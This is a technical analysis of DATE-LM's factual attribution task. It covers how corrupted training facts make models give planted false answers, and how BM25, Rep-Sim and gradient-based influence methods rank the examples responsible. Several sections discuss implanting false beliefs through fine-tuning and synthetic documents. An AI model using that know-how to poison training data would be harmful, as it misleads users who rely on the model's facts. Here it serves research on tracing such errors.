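If a method ranked all 124 Italy examples at the top in random order, its first 50 would include about 25 corrupted ones, for a Recall@50 of 25/62, or about 0.40. A perfect ranking would score 50/62, or 0.81, because the top 50 can't hold all 62 corrupted examples. A random ranking of the whole training set would score about 0.01. A score around 0.4 may therefore mean only that a method can find examples on the right topic.

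Jiao and colleagues don't test the factual task without the correct examples, but they run a similar comparison in another part of DATE-LM, where the goal is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The harder version adds between 66 and 121 examples in which a harmful-sounding request receives a safe response, such as a refusal.

They scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. For Llama-3.1-8B, Rep-Sim's score fell from 0.989 to 0.585, and the best score of any gradient-based method fell from 0.627 to 0.442. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe, fell only from 0.782 to 0.766. About a hundred similar-looking examples were enough to sharply lower the scores of methods that had otherwise done well. In the factual task, there are as many distractors as examples to be found.

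### What happens to the shared words

Jiao and colleagues corrupted the answers to remove the lexical overlap that helped BM25 on FTRACE. The supporting examples for Ferrero are about other subjects, so his name doesn't help find them. But this large change comes from holding out the query prompts and would be the same if every answer were true. The corruption adds a separate difficulty because a search for words associated with Italy no longer returns only the right examples.

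Each query still shares its answer with the matching corrupted examples. The Ferrero query ends in "Canada", and so does every corrupted example about Italy. For 12 of the 20 pairs, the false answer appears nowhere else among the examples about the 20 entities. A rule that ranks every example with the query's answer first could therefore do very well, provided that few of the 3,000 irrelevant facts have the same answer.

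Akyürek and colleagues ran this same-answer control on FTRACE, but Jiao and colleagues don't report a score for it. Without that score, it is hard to tell how much of a method's success on the corrupted set comes from matching the final word.

The introduction to the DATE-LM paper describes yet another procedure for reducing shared words, "semi-synthetic paraphrasing", which would mean rewriting the text while keeping its meaning. The recipe in the main text and the appendix has no such step. It replaces answers, which changes the meaning of the examples but not the wording of the prompts, so two prompts from the same template still share most of their words.

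### Which examples support a query

The data card contains the only description of what a method should find for each query: "a subset of supporting training examples", "particularly those with counterfactually corrupted labels". The word "particularly" implies that the subset may also include examples with uncorrupted labels. DATE-LM's version of FTRACE, published as *ftrace*, is more explicit because each training example has a list of the facts it supports. The card for the corrupted set has no such field, so queries have to be matched to their supporting examples using the entities and the response.

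Several rules would fit the description. If the entities all had the same number of examples, the rules would limit Recall@50 as follows:

| An example supports the query if it has | Supporting examples per query | Highest possible Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|
| any corrupted answer | about 1,240 | 0.04 |
| the same true entity, corrupted or not | about 124 | 0.40 |
| a corrupted answer that matches the query's | about 62, or 124 for shared answers | 0.81, or 0.40 for shared answers |
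| the same true entity and the same false answer | about 62 | 0.81 |

The highest Recall@50 that Jiao and colleagues report is 0.626, so the corrupted examples cannot all count for every query. This score also makes it unlikely that the correct examples about Italy count, but that is less certain, because the limit would be higher than 0.40 if most of the queries came from entities with few examples.

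The most likely rule is the last one. For a query with true entity e and false answer f, the supporting examples would be all the training examples z for which

true_entity(z) = e and response(z) = f.

For the Ferrero query, these are the examples whose true answer is Italy and whose response is Canada. This rule fits the recipe, the data fields and the reported scores, but the scores would also fit a rule that ignores the true answer and accepts any corrupted example with the response Canada. The two rules give the same result for 14 of the 20 pairs and differ for the six that share a false answer.

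The choice matters for those six. A method might rank the corrupted examples about Australia just above those about Italy. Its top 50 could then miss every supporting example if the true entity has to match, but would be perfect if only the false answer has to match.

Whichever rule Jiao and colleagues used, it relies on an assumption about influence, because they know which answers they changed but not which changes made a model say "Canada" for Ferrero. Some of the corrupted examples about Italy may have had no effect on this prompt, while some about Australia may have made the answer more likely. If the rule requires the true entity to match, a method that correctly detected the effect of the Australian examples would lose points.

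## What does a model learn from corrupted facts?

The corrupted examples work as a test only if they change how a model answers prompts outside the training set. In DATE-LM, they changed the answers of all three models, and changed the largest model's answers by far the most. It is harder to determine what the models learned, because no training example is supposed to state the false claim that a method has to trace.

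### The fine-tuning and its effect

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes (epochs) through the 5,473 examples. They used LoRA with a rank of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00001, which scales the size of each parameter change. The two smaller models processed four examples per training step. The 8B model processed one at a time because of memory limits, so it probably took about 27,400 steps, compared with about 6,800 for each of the others.

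The researchers then ran the held-out prompts through each model five times and averaged the results. An answer counts only if it matches the true entity or its planted replacement exactly, ignoring capitalization. The table shows the rate of each without and with training on the facts about the 20 entities. The last column shows the share of answers that matched neither.

| Model | Planted false answers | Correct answers | Other answers |
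|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2.3% → 9.1% | 24.2% → 29.3% | 73.5% → 61.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8% → 13.6% | 51.2% → 57.0% | 48.0% → 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% → 43.6% | 85.5% → 37.2% | 12.6% → 19.2% |

Jiao and colleagues label the first figure in each pair "No Fact" but don't define the label. It could refer to the pretrained model or to a model fine-tuned only on the 3,000 irrelevant facts. If it refers to the pretrained model, part of the rise in correct answers for the two small models may come from learning to reply with a short entity name.

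The 8B model lost more than half of its correct answers. Of the prompts it completed with either the true entity or the planted one, it completed 54% with the planted one, close to the even split in the training data. The share was 19% for Llama-3.2-1B and 24% for Pythia-1B.

The extra training steps may explain part of this gap, but model size may matter too. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, with the same training settings throughout, to teach four models false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. They then tested the models on connected facts they had previously got right. Errors spread least in the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, and persisted further from the changed fact in the larger ones.

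### From false answers to queries

A held-out prompt becomes a query for a model only if the model gives the planted false answer in all five runs. All five runs use the same trained model. If Jiao and colleagues had fine-tuned it again with the examples in a different order, it might have made different mistakes, which would have changed the set of queries.

The data card for *Counterfact* lists 66 queries for Pythia-1B, 36 for Llama-3.2-1B and 115 for Llama-3.1-8B. The rates above put an upper limit on these counts. A prompt that produces the false answer in every run counts fully toward the average rate, so the number of queries can't exceed that rate multiplied by the number of held-out prompts, which the recipe implies is about 275.

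| Model | False-answer rate | Limit with 275 prompts | Limit with 264 prompts | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 25 | 24 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6% | 37 | 36 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 120 | 115 | 115 |

Both Llama counts fit 275 prompts and match 264 exactly. A total of 264 is plausible, because taking 10% of each entity's prompts and rounding down would lose about half a prompt for each of the 20 entities. If that total is right, the Llama models repeated every planted false answer in all five runs, and the consistency rule excluded nothing. The models must then have given these answers a high probability, or the researchers must have used little or no randomness in generating them. A model that had a 0.5 probability of answering "Canada" in each run would do so in all five only 3% of the time.

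The 66 Pythia queries don't fit the reported rate of 9.1%, which would require at least 725 held-out prompts, and the data card lists the same 5,473 training examples for all three models. The rate and the queries may come from different versions of the fine-tuned model, the selection rule may have been looser for Pythia, or the rate may be a misprint. Jiao and colleagues published their trained models, so anyone could run the Pythia model on the 66 prompts and see whether it gives the planted answers. If it often doesn't, some of the Pythia queries test a method on mistakes that the model rarely makes.

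The small number of queries also limits what the benchmark can measure. With 36 queries, each one accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the average score, and queries about the same entity aren't independent because they share supporting examples. Models are also hard to compare because each has its own queries. Because the benchmark includes only consistent errors, the false-answer rate in the removal tests starts at 100% and can only fall.

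### One false fact or a general substitution?

If the training set contains no other version of the Ferrero prompt, the model can't have memorized the claim that he died in Canada. It must have generalized from examples such as the one about the cheese. It may have learned to often substitute "Canada" when a prompt calls for "Italy". A simpler possibility is that "Canada" became a more likely ending for every prompt that asks for a country.

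This simpler effect does occur. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call it priming. They used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords, one of which happened to be "Canada", and trained language models on one text at a time. One text associated joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The priming score is the average, over prompts x on the same theme, of

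p_after(keyword | x) / p_before(keyword | x),

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of the keyword before and after training. Priming was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs.

Priming was strongest when the keyword had been unlikely in its original text, and there was little priming above a probability of about 0.001. A model that has learned where caciocavallo comes from probably gives "Canada" a very low probability, so the corrupted examples should cause priming.

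Still, priming can't account for most of the 8B model's false answers. If "Canada" had become more likely for all countries, the model would also give it when the correct answer is France or Germany. Those answers would count as "other", because the planted replacements for France and Germany are Poland and Greece. "Other" answers rose by only 6.6 percentage points, while planted ones rose by 41.7. The model seems to have learned which replacement belongs to which entity. For guitar and opera, this kind of learning is harder to separate from priming, since each is the only entity of its type in the set.

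A specific substitution also fits one account of how new facts damage old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares three explanations for the damage. Fine-tuning may teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, new facts may compete with old ones for limited storage, or new facts may interfere with old ones that have overlapping internal representations. Only the third explanation predicts that damage will be concentrated among similar entities, and the paper concludes that overlap in meaning drives the interference.

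To apply a substitution to Ferrero, the model has to recognize that the correct answer to his prompt is "Italy". The fine-tuning set isn't meant to supply this, so the model must get it from pretraining or from cues such as his surname. The 8B model's results show that prior knowledge is often involved. Before training on the 20 entities, it failed to answer 14.5% of the held-out prompts correctly. Afterwards it gave the planted answer to 43.6%. Even if those include every prompt it had missed before, at least two thirds of the planted answers (29.1 percentage points) replaced correct ones.

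The false answer about Ferrero may therefore have two sources. Fine-tuning supplied "Canada", while pretraining may have supplied the link between Ferrero and Italy that made the substitution apply. An attribution method that searches only the 5,473 examples would miss any source in the pretraining data.

### Competition with earlier knowledge

False facts tend to replace true ones more completely when the training data states them directly. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tested single updates to facts from CounterFact, the source of DATE-LM's prompts. After a LoRA update, a 4B model still gave the old answer to 9.81% of reworded prompts, while the 8B model in DATE-LM gave the correct answer to 37.2% of held-out prompts. The comparison is loose, partly because half of DATE-LM's examples about each entity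 reinforce the truth.

Direct training doesn't always work so well. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on facts with altered answers. For facts the model hadn't known beforehand, it gave the altered answer 55.6% of the time, the correct answer 7.1% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. Not knowing a fact beforehand was evidently not enough to make the model reliably adopt the false answer.

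Facts left out of fine-tuning can also deteriorate on their own. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 pairs of biological terms and their identifiers that a model knew at the start. Pairs included in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to deteriorate than those left out. The sample is small, but DATE-LM's held-out prompts resemble the pairs that were left out. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training on new individuals quickly erased earlier knowledge, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old data reduced this forgetting, and DATE-LM's correct examples and irrelevant facts may protect earlier knowledge in a similar way.

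Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of damage on a larger scale. They examined about 139,000 cases in which a model got a connected fact right before an update, and found that it got about 36% of them wrong afterwards. The entities' names usually had little in common, and similarity between names was only weakly correlated with errors (r = 0.05). Facts were more vulnerable if many other facts shared their answer, which probably applies to DATE-LM entities such as Italy and France.

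A fall in correct answers is poor evidence that a model has learned a planted substitution, because the model may only have forgotten the original fact. Zhang and colleagues count any wrong answer as damage, whereas Jiao and colleagues require the model to give the specific replacement. This stricter rule excludes most cases of ordinary forgetting from the queries.

The planted answers may not amount to firm beliefs either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a false claim as true. Consistency between the documents and direct reinforcement of the claim mattered most, and the apparent credibility of the sources mattered much less. DATE-LM's data lacks both consistency and direct reinforcement for Ferrero, since the examples about Italian subjects are split between Italy and Canada and no document is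 meant to repeat the claim about his death. Jiao and colleagues test only the short completion, so a model that answers "Canada" might contradict itself if asked about Ferrero in another way.

Training on many false facts can also teach a model a general pattern that extends beyond those facts. In a setup very different from DATE-LM's, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a tag at the start of its document. The aim was to make a model accept any new fact placed in that tag. In some tests, this worked less well than training on each fact separately, but acceptance kept rising with the number of training facts.

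### Is this factual attribution?

Jiao and colleagues define factual attribution as tracing the facts in a model's output to "supporting evidence in its training data". By that definition, the Ferrero query is a strange test. The example about caciocavallo would not help an auditor looking for such evidence, and about 62 corrupted examples teach the same replacement, so there may be no particular example to find. The task is closer to what *TRAK* calls behavior tracing, which aims to explain an output whether or not any training example states it.

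In other benchmarks, the training data does state the answer to each query, and an attribution method has to find where. Li and colleagues trained models on fabricated articles and left out only the questions about them, so every question has a training article that contains its answer. Yu and colleagues argue that their invented facts also make the correct sources unambiguous.

There is still a good argument for DATE-LM's version. Models make false statements that appear nowhere in their training data, and an engineer investigating an error can't know in advance whether a training document states it. If the error came from a pattern across many examples, a method that only searches for matching statements will miss the cause.

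DATE-LM also has better evidence of causation than a benchmark that labels sentences by their content. Without the facts about the 20 entities, the 8B model gave planted answers only 1.9% of the time, so about 96% of its planted answers seem to depend on those examples. The figure is about 94% for Llama-3.2-1B and about 75% for Pythia-1B, if the reported Pythia rates are right. This evidence applies only to the examples as a group.

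The task can fairly be called "factual attribution" only if the term means finding what influenced a factual answer, rather than what supports it. A high score doesn't show that a method could find the one document that taught a model a particular falsehood. To test both abilities, researchers could, for half of the queries, add direct statements of the false claim to the training set, such as a sentence saying that Ferrero died in Canada. A method that traces individual facts should rank that sentence above the one about the cheese.

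## How do text and representation matching rank training examples?

DATE-LM uses two retrieval baselines for factual attribution. BM25 compares the words of a query with the words of each training example. Rep-Sim compares the vectors that the fine-tuned model produces for the two texts.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 ignores word order. An example earns points for each query word it contains, and rare words earn more. Akyürek and colleagues used a variant called BM25+, in which the score of training example z for query q is

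score(z, q) = Σ R(t) × [F(t, z) + 1],

summed over the words t in the query, where

R(t) = log((N + 1) / N(t))

F(t, z) = (k + 1) f / (k (1 − b + b L/A) + f).

R(t) is the rarity of the word t, N is the number of training examples, and N(t) is the number that contain t. Among DATE-LM's 5,473 examples, a word that occurs in 2,000 has a rarity of 1.0, a word that occurs in 40 has a rarity of 4.9, and a word that occurs in five has a rarity of 7.0.

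F(t, z) depends on f, the number of times the word occurs in the example, and is zero if the word is absent. With k = 1.5 and an example of average length, F is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 1.67 for three, and it can never exceed 2.5. Because DATE-LM's prompts are so short, most words occur only once and repetition hardly matters.

The fraction L/A corrects for length, where L is the number of words in the example and A is the average of L over the training set. A long text matches more queries by chance because it contains more words, and b controls how much the formula reduces its score for this. With b = 0.75, one match in an example twice the average length gives an F of 0.69.

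The "+ 1" does not affect the ranking. The published formula adds it for every query word, whether or not the example contains that word, so all examples receive the same bonus. The calculations below leave it out and use the common settings k = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

### Scoring three examples for the Ferrero query

The query is "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", with the false answer "Canada". Consider three training examples:

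- **Corrupted, with different wording:** "Caciocavallo was created in the country of", with the answer "Canada".
- **Correct, with similar wording:** "Alessandro Volta's life ended in", with the answer "Italy". This example is made up.
- **Irrelevant:** "Michel Denisot is a native speaker of the language", with the answer "French". The prompt comes from *relation counterfact*, a published table of records from the same source as DATE-LM's facts, and may not be in DATE-LM's training set.

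Akyürek and colleagues split text at spaces and treated an example's answer as part of its text, and the same rules apply here. Suppose that "in" occurs in 2,000 training examples, "life" and "ended" in 40 each, and "Canada" in 125, and that the average example is eight words long. The figure for "Canada" roughly follows from DATE-LM's recipe, and the others are guesses.

The caciocavallo example has eight words, so each match has an F of 1. It shares only "in" with the prompt, so its score is 1.01. The Volta example has six words, which raises F to 1.13. It shares "life", "ended" and "in" with the prompt, so its score is 1.13 × (4.92 + 4.92 + 1.01), or about 12.2.

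The table shows how these scores change when BM25 also receives the query's answer. It includes the caciocavallo example before it was corrupted and a corrupted version of the Volta example.

| Training example | Query without "Canada" | Query with "Canada" |
|---|---|---|
| Caciocavallo … Canada (corrupted) | 1.01 | 4.79 |
| Caciocavallo … Italy (before corruption) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Volta … Italy (correct) | 12.22 | 12.22 |
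| Volta … Canada (if corrupted) | 12.22 | 16.48 |
| Denisot … French (irrelevant) | 0 | 0 |

If the query text leaves out the answer, replacing "Italy" with "Canada" does not change an example's score, so BM25 cannot separate corrupted examples from correct ones. If the query text includes the answer, the replacement adds 3.78 points to the caciocavallo example's score because the example then shares the word "Canada" with the query.

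Even so, the correct Volta example scores far higher than the corrupted caciocavallo one. "Canada" is fairly common in this training set because two entities have it as their replacement, so it adds fewer points than "life" or "ended". The phrase "life ended in" is unrelated to Italy, yet it adds more than twice as many points as the answer.

DATE-LM's design weakens word matching because the supporting examples share the query's answer, but their other words depend on the template. If two of the 40 examples containing "life ended in" are corrupted examples about Italy, those two would probably rank first, followed by most of the other 38. That would leave about ten places in the top 50 for the remaining 60 or so supporting examples, limiting Recall@50 to about 0.19. Matching only on the answer, as the same-answer control does, would avoid this problem.

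Names can also help. If only five examples contain "Pietro", a match on that word adds about 7 points, nearly twice as many as a match on "Canada". The name is Italian, so those examples are more likely than most to have "Italy" as their true answer. "Ferrero's" is less useful, because splitting at spaces makes it a different word from "Ferrero".

### Does DATE-LM's BM25 see the false answer?

Jiao and colleagues say that BM25 ranks training examples by lexical overlap with the query, but their paper doesn't specify whether the query includes the answer. It could be either, since *Counterfact* stores prompts and responses in separate fields.

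Their results suggest that it does. Imagine a version of BM25 that never sees the answer but always places the Italian examples first, in random order. Half of them are corrupted, so the first corrupted example has a probability of 1/2 of being in first place, 1/4 of being in second and 1/8 of being in third. The expected reciprocal rank is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

A real word search would do worse, because it would also return examples that use the same template but are about other entities. BM25's reported MRR is between 0.68 and 0.83, depending on the model.

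This evidence isn't conclusive. DATE-LM's queries are prompts that the model completed with the planted false answer. The model may be more likely to give that answer when the training examples most similar to the prompt are corrupted. If so, BM25 could score above 0.69 without using the answer.

Including the answer in the BM25 query would be fair. An engineer investigating a false statement knows what the model said, and gradient-based methods use the answer to compute the loss. Withholding it only from BM25 would put BM25 at a disadvantage.

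### Comparing the model's representations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a vector, called a hidden state, which combines information about that token and the tokens before it. Rep-Sim takes the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each text. If h_z is this vector for a training example and h_q is the vector for the query, the score is their cosine similarity,

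cos(h_z, h_q) = (h_z · h_q) / (|h_z| |h_q|).

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths.

In the kind of model DATE-LM uses, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. The model also makes its prediction from the last layer. Li and colleagues explain that it scores each possible next token w by the product h · W_w, where h is the last token's hidden state in that layer and W_w is a fixed vector for w. Two prompts with similar final hidden states therefore lead to similar predictions.

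This lets Rep-Sim find connections that BM25 can't. "Died in" and "life ended in" share only one word but lead to the same kind of answer. The model may also associate both Ferrero and caciocavallo with Italy, though their prompts share only the word "in". If fine-tuning has taught the model to complete both prompts with "Canada", that may also make their final states similar, even if the text stops before the answer.

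Jiao and colleagues don't say whether the last token belongs to the prompt or to the response. If the text ends with the prompt, the vector represents the model's prediction of the answer. If the text includes the response, the last token is "Canada" or "Italy", and the vector also reflects which answer the example contains, so corrupted examples are easier to tell from correct ones.

Rep-Sim needs one forward pass through the model for each example, without the backward pass that computes a gradient. When Jiao and colleagues selected fine-tuning data on one GPU, Rep-Sim methods took close to 4 hours, while methods that compare gradients took about 9.

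### Why Rep-Sim counts as a baseline

Jiao and colleagues call a method a "non-attribution baseline" if it doesn't estimate the impact of training examples on the model. Rep-Sim fits this definition, even though its vectors come from the fine-tuned model, because it measures how similarly the model represents two texts. Their representations could be similar whether or not training on one text affected the model's output on the other.

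A simplified case shows what is missing. Suppose that training changes only the output vectors W. A small training step on example z then lowers the loss on query q by an amount proportional to

(h_z · h_q) × (e_z · e_q),

where e is the model's error, meaning its predicted probabilities minus the correct ones (1 for the training answer and 0 for everything else). Rep-Sim measures something close to the first factor and leaves out the second.

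Suppose the model gives Italy and Canada a probability of ½ each for every Italian prompt. For the Ferrero query with the answer "Canada", the error is ½ for Italy and −½ for Canada. The corrupted caciocavallo example has the same error, so the second factor is ½ and training on that example makes "Canada" more likely for Ferrero. An example with the answer "Italy" has the opposite error, so the factor is −½ and training on that example makes "Canada" less likely. Rep-Sim gives both examples the same score if it uses only the prompts and their hidden states are equally similar to the query's.

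Saturation affects Rep-Sim less because its score leaves out the error, so it doesn't shrink when the model already predicts an answer with near certainty.

The FTRACE results also suggest that much of the similarity depends little on learning the facts. Embed, the representation-based method in that study, did only slightly worse with the pretrained model than with the fine-tuned one, so most of its success on these facts did not depend on the model having trained on the examples it was supposed to find.

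The classification is partly a convention. Akyürek and colleagues classified the methods differently. DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* list Rep-Sim as a "Similarity" method and BM25 as a "Lexical" one, and use "Baseline" only for tools such as safety classifiers.

### Averages and other layers

Unlike Rep-Sim, Embed averages the hidden states over all tokens and did best with the output of the embedding layer rather than the last layer.

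At that layer, each token has a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Averaging these vectors discards word order, so the result is similar to BM25 without the rarity weights. It can also match related words, but common words count as much as names.

For "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", Embed's top two sentences were about an artist and a silent-film actress who were also called Leighton. The sentence about a piano fantasia by Kenneth Leighton, the composer, came third. For "Mishal Husain works for ___", where the answer is the BBC, Embed's second result was about a BBC sitcom and didn't mention Husain.

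The finding about the embedding layer doesn't apply to Rep-Sim, which uses only the last token, because that token's embedding identifies only the token itself. If the text ended with the prompt, every example ending in "in" would match the Ferrero query perfectly. If the text also included the answer, the method would do little more than match the final word.

RDS+, another variant, averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, weighted by each token's position. Jiao and colleagues tested it only for selecting fine-tuning data. On three benchmarks, models trained on its selections scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than models trained on Rep-Sim's. Scores varied by about as much between random selections, so this is weak evidence that averaging is better. Averaging could hurt on corrupted facts, because it would give more weight to the wording of the template.

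Li and colleagues use another variant in a method called SteerFuse. They score a document by averaging the target model's hidden states over it and comparing the result with the sum of the output vectors W for the words in the answer. A high score means the document's representation points toward that answer. SteerFuse combines this score with one from a separate text encoder, but this improved Recall@10 by only 2.0 points on average over the better of the two scores alone.

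### Separate text encoders

A dense text encoder is a smaller model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A search system can encode all the training examples in advance and rank them by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Like BM25, this method doesn't use the model whose answer is being traced.

Li and colleagues tested four such encoders on FakeWiki, their collection of fabricated articles. They gave each encoder either the target model's answer alone or the question and answer together. They also tried obfuscated questions, which replace many of the content words with unrelated words and include a key to the replacements. The table shows the percentage of queries with at least one valid source in the top ten, for answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

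| Encoder | Clean question: answer only | Clean: question and answer | Obfuscated question: answer only | Obfuscated: question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-MiniLM | 3.7 | 28.9 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| SBERT-MPNet | 3.6 | 29.1 | 32.4 | 3.9 |
| BGE-base | 4.3 | 33.3 | 37.3 | 13.4 |
| Contriever | 3.6 | 5.1 | 27.9 | 10.8 |

The text given to the encoder usually mattered more than the choice of encoder. Adding the question to the answer helped when the question was clean, probably because a short answer such as a date or a name could fit many articles. It hurt when the question was obfuscated, since most of the question's words had nothing to do with the source. Answers to obfuscated questions worked much better on their own than answers to clean ones, perhaps because they were longer and repeated more of the subject matter. A retrieval baseline may therefore perform poorly because its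 query text was badly chosen.

Li and colleagues also tested MinHash, a lexical method, which found a valid source for at most 0.1% of the queries in these tests. They didn't test BM25, and this result is weak evidence of how it would perform. MinHash estimates the fraction of two texts' combined word sequences that appear in both. Even if a 10-word answer appeared in full in a 300-word article, this fraction would be only about 3%. BM25 can rank an article highly because of a few rare shared words, even if most of the article doesn't match.

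FakeWiki includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions. Text encoders have much the same difficulty with these as with the correct examples in DATE-LM, which are about the right entity but have the wrong answer for the query.

Jiao and colleagues didn't test a separate encoder on corrupted facts. Such an encoder might connect Ferrero with caciocavallo from what it had learned about Italy, and the word "Canada" in the query could help it rank the corrupted examples higher. But it would have no access to the substitution that the fine-tuned model had learned, which Rep-Sim's vectors may reflect.

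## How do gradient-based methods rank training examples?

Gradient-based methods estimate how much training on an example changed the model's answer to a query. DATE-LM tests five of them on corrupted facts: Grad-Dot, Grad-Sim, LESS, DataInf and EK-FAC. All five compare the gradient of the loss on the query with the gradient of the loss on each training example. They differ mainly in how they rescale the gradients before comparing them.

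### The effect of one training step

In its simplest form, a training step on example z changes the parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g_z,

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on query q becomes approximately

L(q, θ′) ≈ L(q, θ) − η (g_q · g_z),

where g_q is the query's gradient. The dot product g_q · g_z multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, a step on z lowers the query's loss and makes the traced answer more likely. If it is negative, the step makes the answer less likely.

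TracIn, the method that Akyürek and colleagues tested on FTRACE, adds up these effects over the whole of training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ η_t (g_q · g_z).

The sum covers the steps t that used example z, with both gradients computed at that step's parameters. Saving the parameters at every step would take too much storage, so researchers use a few checkpoints. Grad-Dot uses a single checkpoint.

The dot product includes the information that Rep-Sim leaves out. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, write it out for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. For each token, let a be the layer's input vector and d the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's contribution to the dot product is then

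Σ (a_t · a_s) × (d_t · d_s),

summed over all pairs of a token t in the training example and a token s in the query. The a vectors compare how the model represents the two texts. The d vectors carry the model's prediction errors, so they can separate a corrupted example from a correct one about the same entity.

Saturation shrinks the d vectors. For a one-token answer to which the model gives probability p, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 50 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A model that has gone through the training set five times may have memorized some corrupted examples, and Grad-Dot would then rank them low because their gradients are small.

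### Long gradients

Grad-Sim applies Rep-Sim's cosine similarity to gradients, dividing the dot product g_q · g_z by the lengths |g_q| and |g_z|. Only the division by |g_z| affects the ranking for a single query, since |g_q| is the same for every training example. It removes the advantage of examples with long gradients, which can otherwise rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A supporting example has the gradient (0.6, 0.5), which points in almost the same direction, and an outlier has (5, −1). The dot product is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for the supporting example and 5 − 1 = 4 for the outlier, so Grad-Dot ranks the outlier first. The cosines are about 0.996 and 0.555, so Grad-Sim ranks the supporting example first.

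The cosine also discards useful information, because an example with a longer gradient changes the model more. A very small step on the outlier would lower the query's loss more than the same step on the supporting example. But Jiao and colleagues find that methods based on the cosine usually do better, and they cite earlier work that found gradient dot products less stable in language models.

### Influence functions

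Grad-Dot estimates the effect of one step, whereas the influence function that Koh and Liang introduced in 2017 estimates the effect of leaving an example out of training. Their derivation assumes that training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all N examples. At this minimum, the gradients of the N examples average to zero. Removing z takes away its contribution to that average, g_z/N, so the minimum moves.

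How far it moves depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. The Hessian H is a matrix that records the curvature in every direction. To restore the balance, the parameters have to move by Δ, where HΔ = g_z/N, so Δ = H⁻¹g_z/N. The loss on the query then changes by

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/N) g_q · H⁻¹ g_z.

The left side defines leave-one-out influence. The right side is Grad-Dot's score with the inverse Hessian inserted between the two gradients. The factor 1/N doesn't affect the ranking.

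The inverse Hessian divides a gradient's component in each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Where the curvature is high, the other examples constrain the parameters, so removing one example has little effect. If the two-parameter model has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the inverse Hessian divides the first number in a gradient by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The supporting example then scores 0.6/4 + 0.5 = 0.65 and the outlier scores 5/4 − 1 = 0.25, so the supporting example ranks first.

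Curvature also makes the single-step estimate less reliable at larger learning rates. If the query's loss has the same curvature, a step on the outlier with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers that loss by about 0.035, compared with 0.011 for the supporting example. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step on the outlier overshoots and raises the loss by 0.105, while the step on the supporting example lowers it by 0.102.

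The influence function relies on several assumptions:

- Training has reached a minimum.
- The curvature is positive in every direction, so that H has an inverse.
- Removing one example changes the parameters so little that the curvature stays the same.
- The final parameters depend only on the data, and not on its order or on the length of training.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the conditions on convergence and curvature rarely hold in modern deep learning. In DATE-LM, training stops after five epochs whether or not the model has reached a minimum. A model with many more parameters than training examples also usually has many directions in which the loss is almost flat.

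The usual remedy for flat directions is damping, which adds a small constant λ to every curvature before inverting. Jiao and colleagues chose λ = 0.0000001 for EK-FAC and 0.00001 for DataInf after searching over settings. With so little damping, EK-FAC gives a completely flat direction ten million times the weight of a direction with a curvature of 1. A very large λ would make all the weights nearly equal, so the ranking would match Grad-Dot's.

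### Short and long training runs

Grad-Dot and the influence function can be seen as the two ends of one scale. Suppose that the two-parameter model trains on all its examples at every step, with a learning rate of 0.01, and that the gradients and curvatures stay constant. Leaving an example out changes every step slightly, and each later step undoes part of the change. After n steps, the weight of a direction with curvature h is

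(1 − (1 − ηh)ⁿ) / h.

When n is small, this is close to ηn in every direction, which gives Grad-Dot's ranking. As n grows, it approaches 1/h, the influence function's weight. The table shows the scores at three points in training.

| Training steps | Supporting example | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The outlier has more influence for about the first 130 steps, and the supporting example has more after that. The correct ranking therefore depends on how long the model is trained, and neither method is guaranteed to be right for a run that stops in between.

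### How EK-FAC and DataInf approximate the inverse

The Hessian has one row and one column for every trained parameter. A LoRA matrix in DATE-LM might have 8 rows and 2,048 columns, or 16,384 parameters. The Hessian for this matrix alone would have about 268 million entries. For a million trained parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries.

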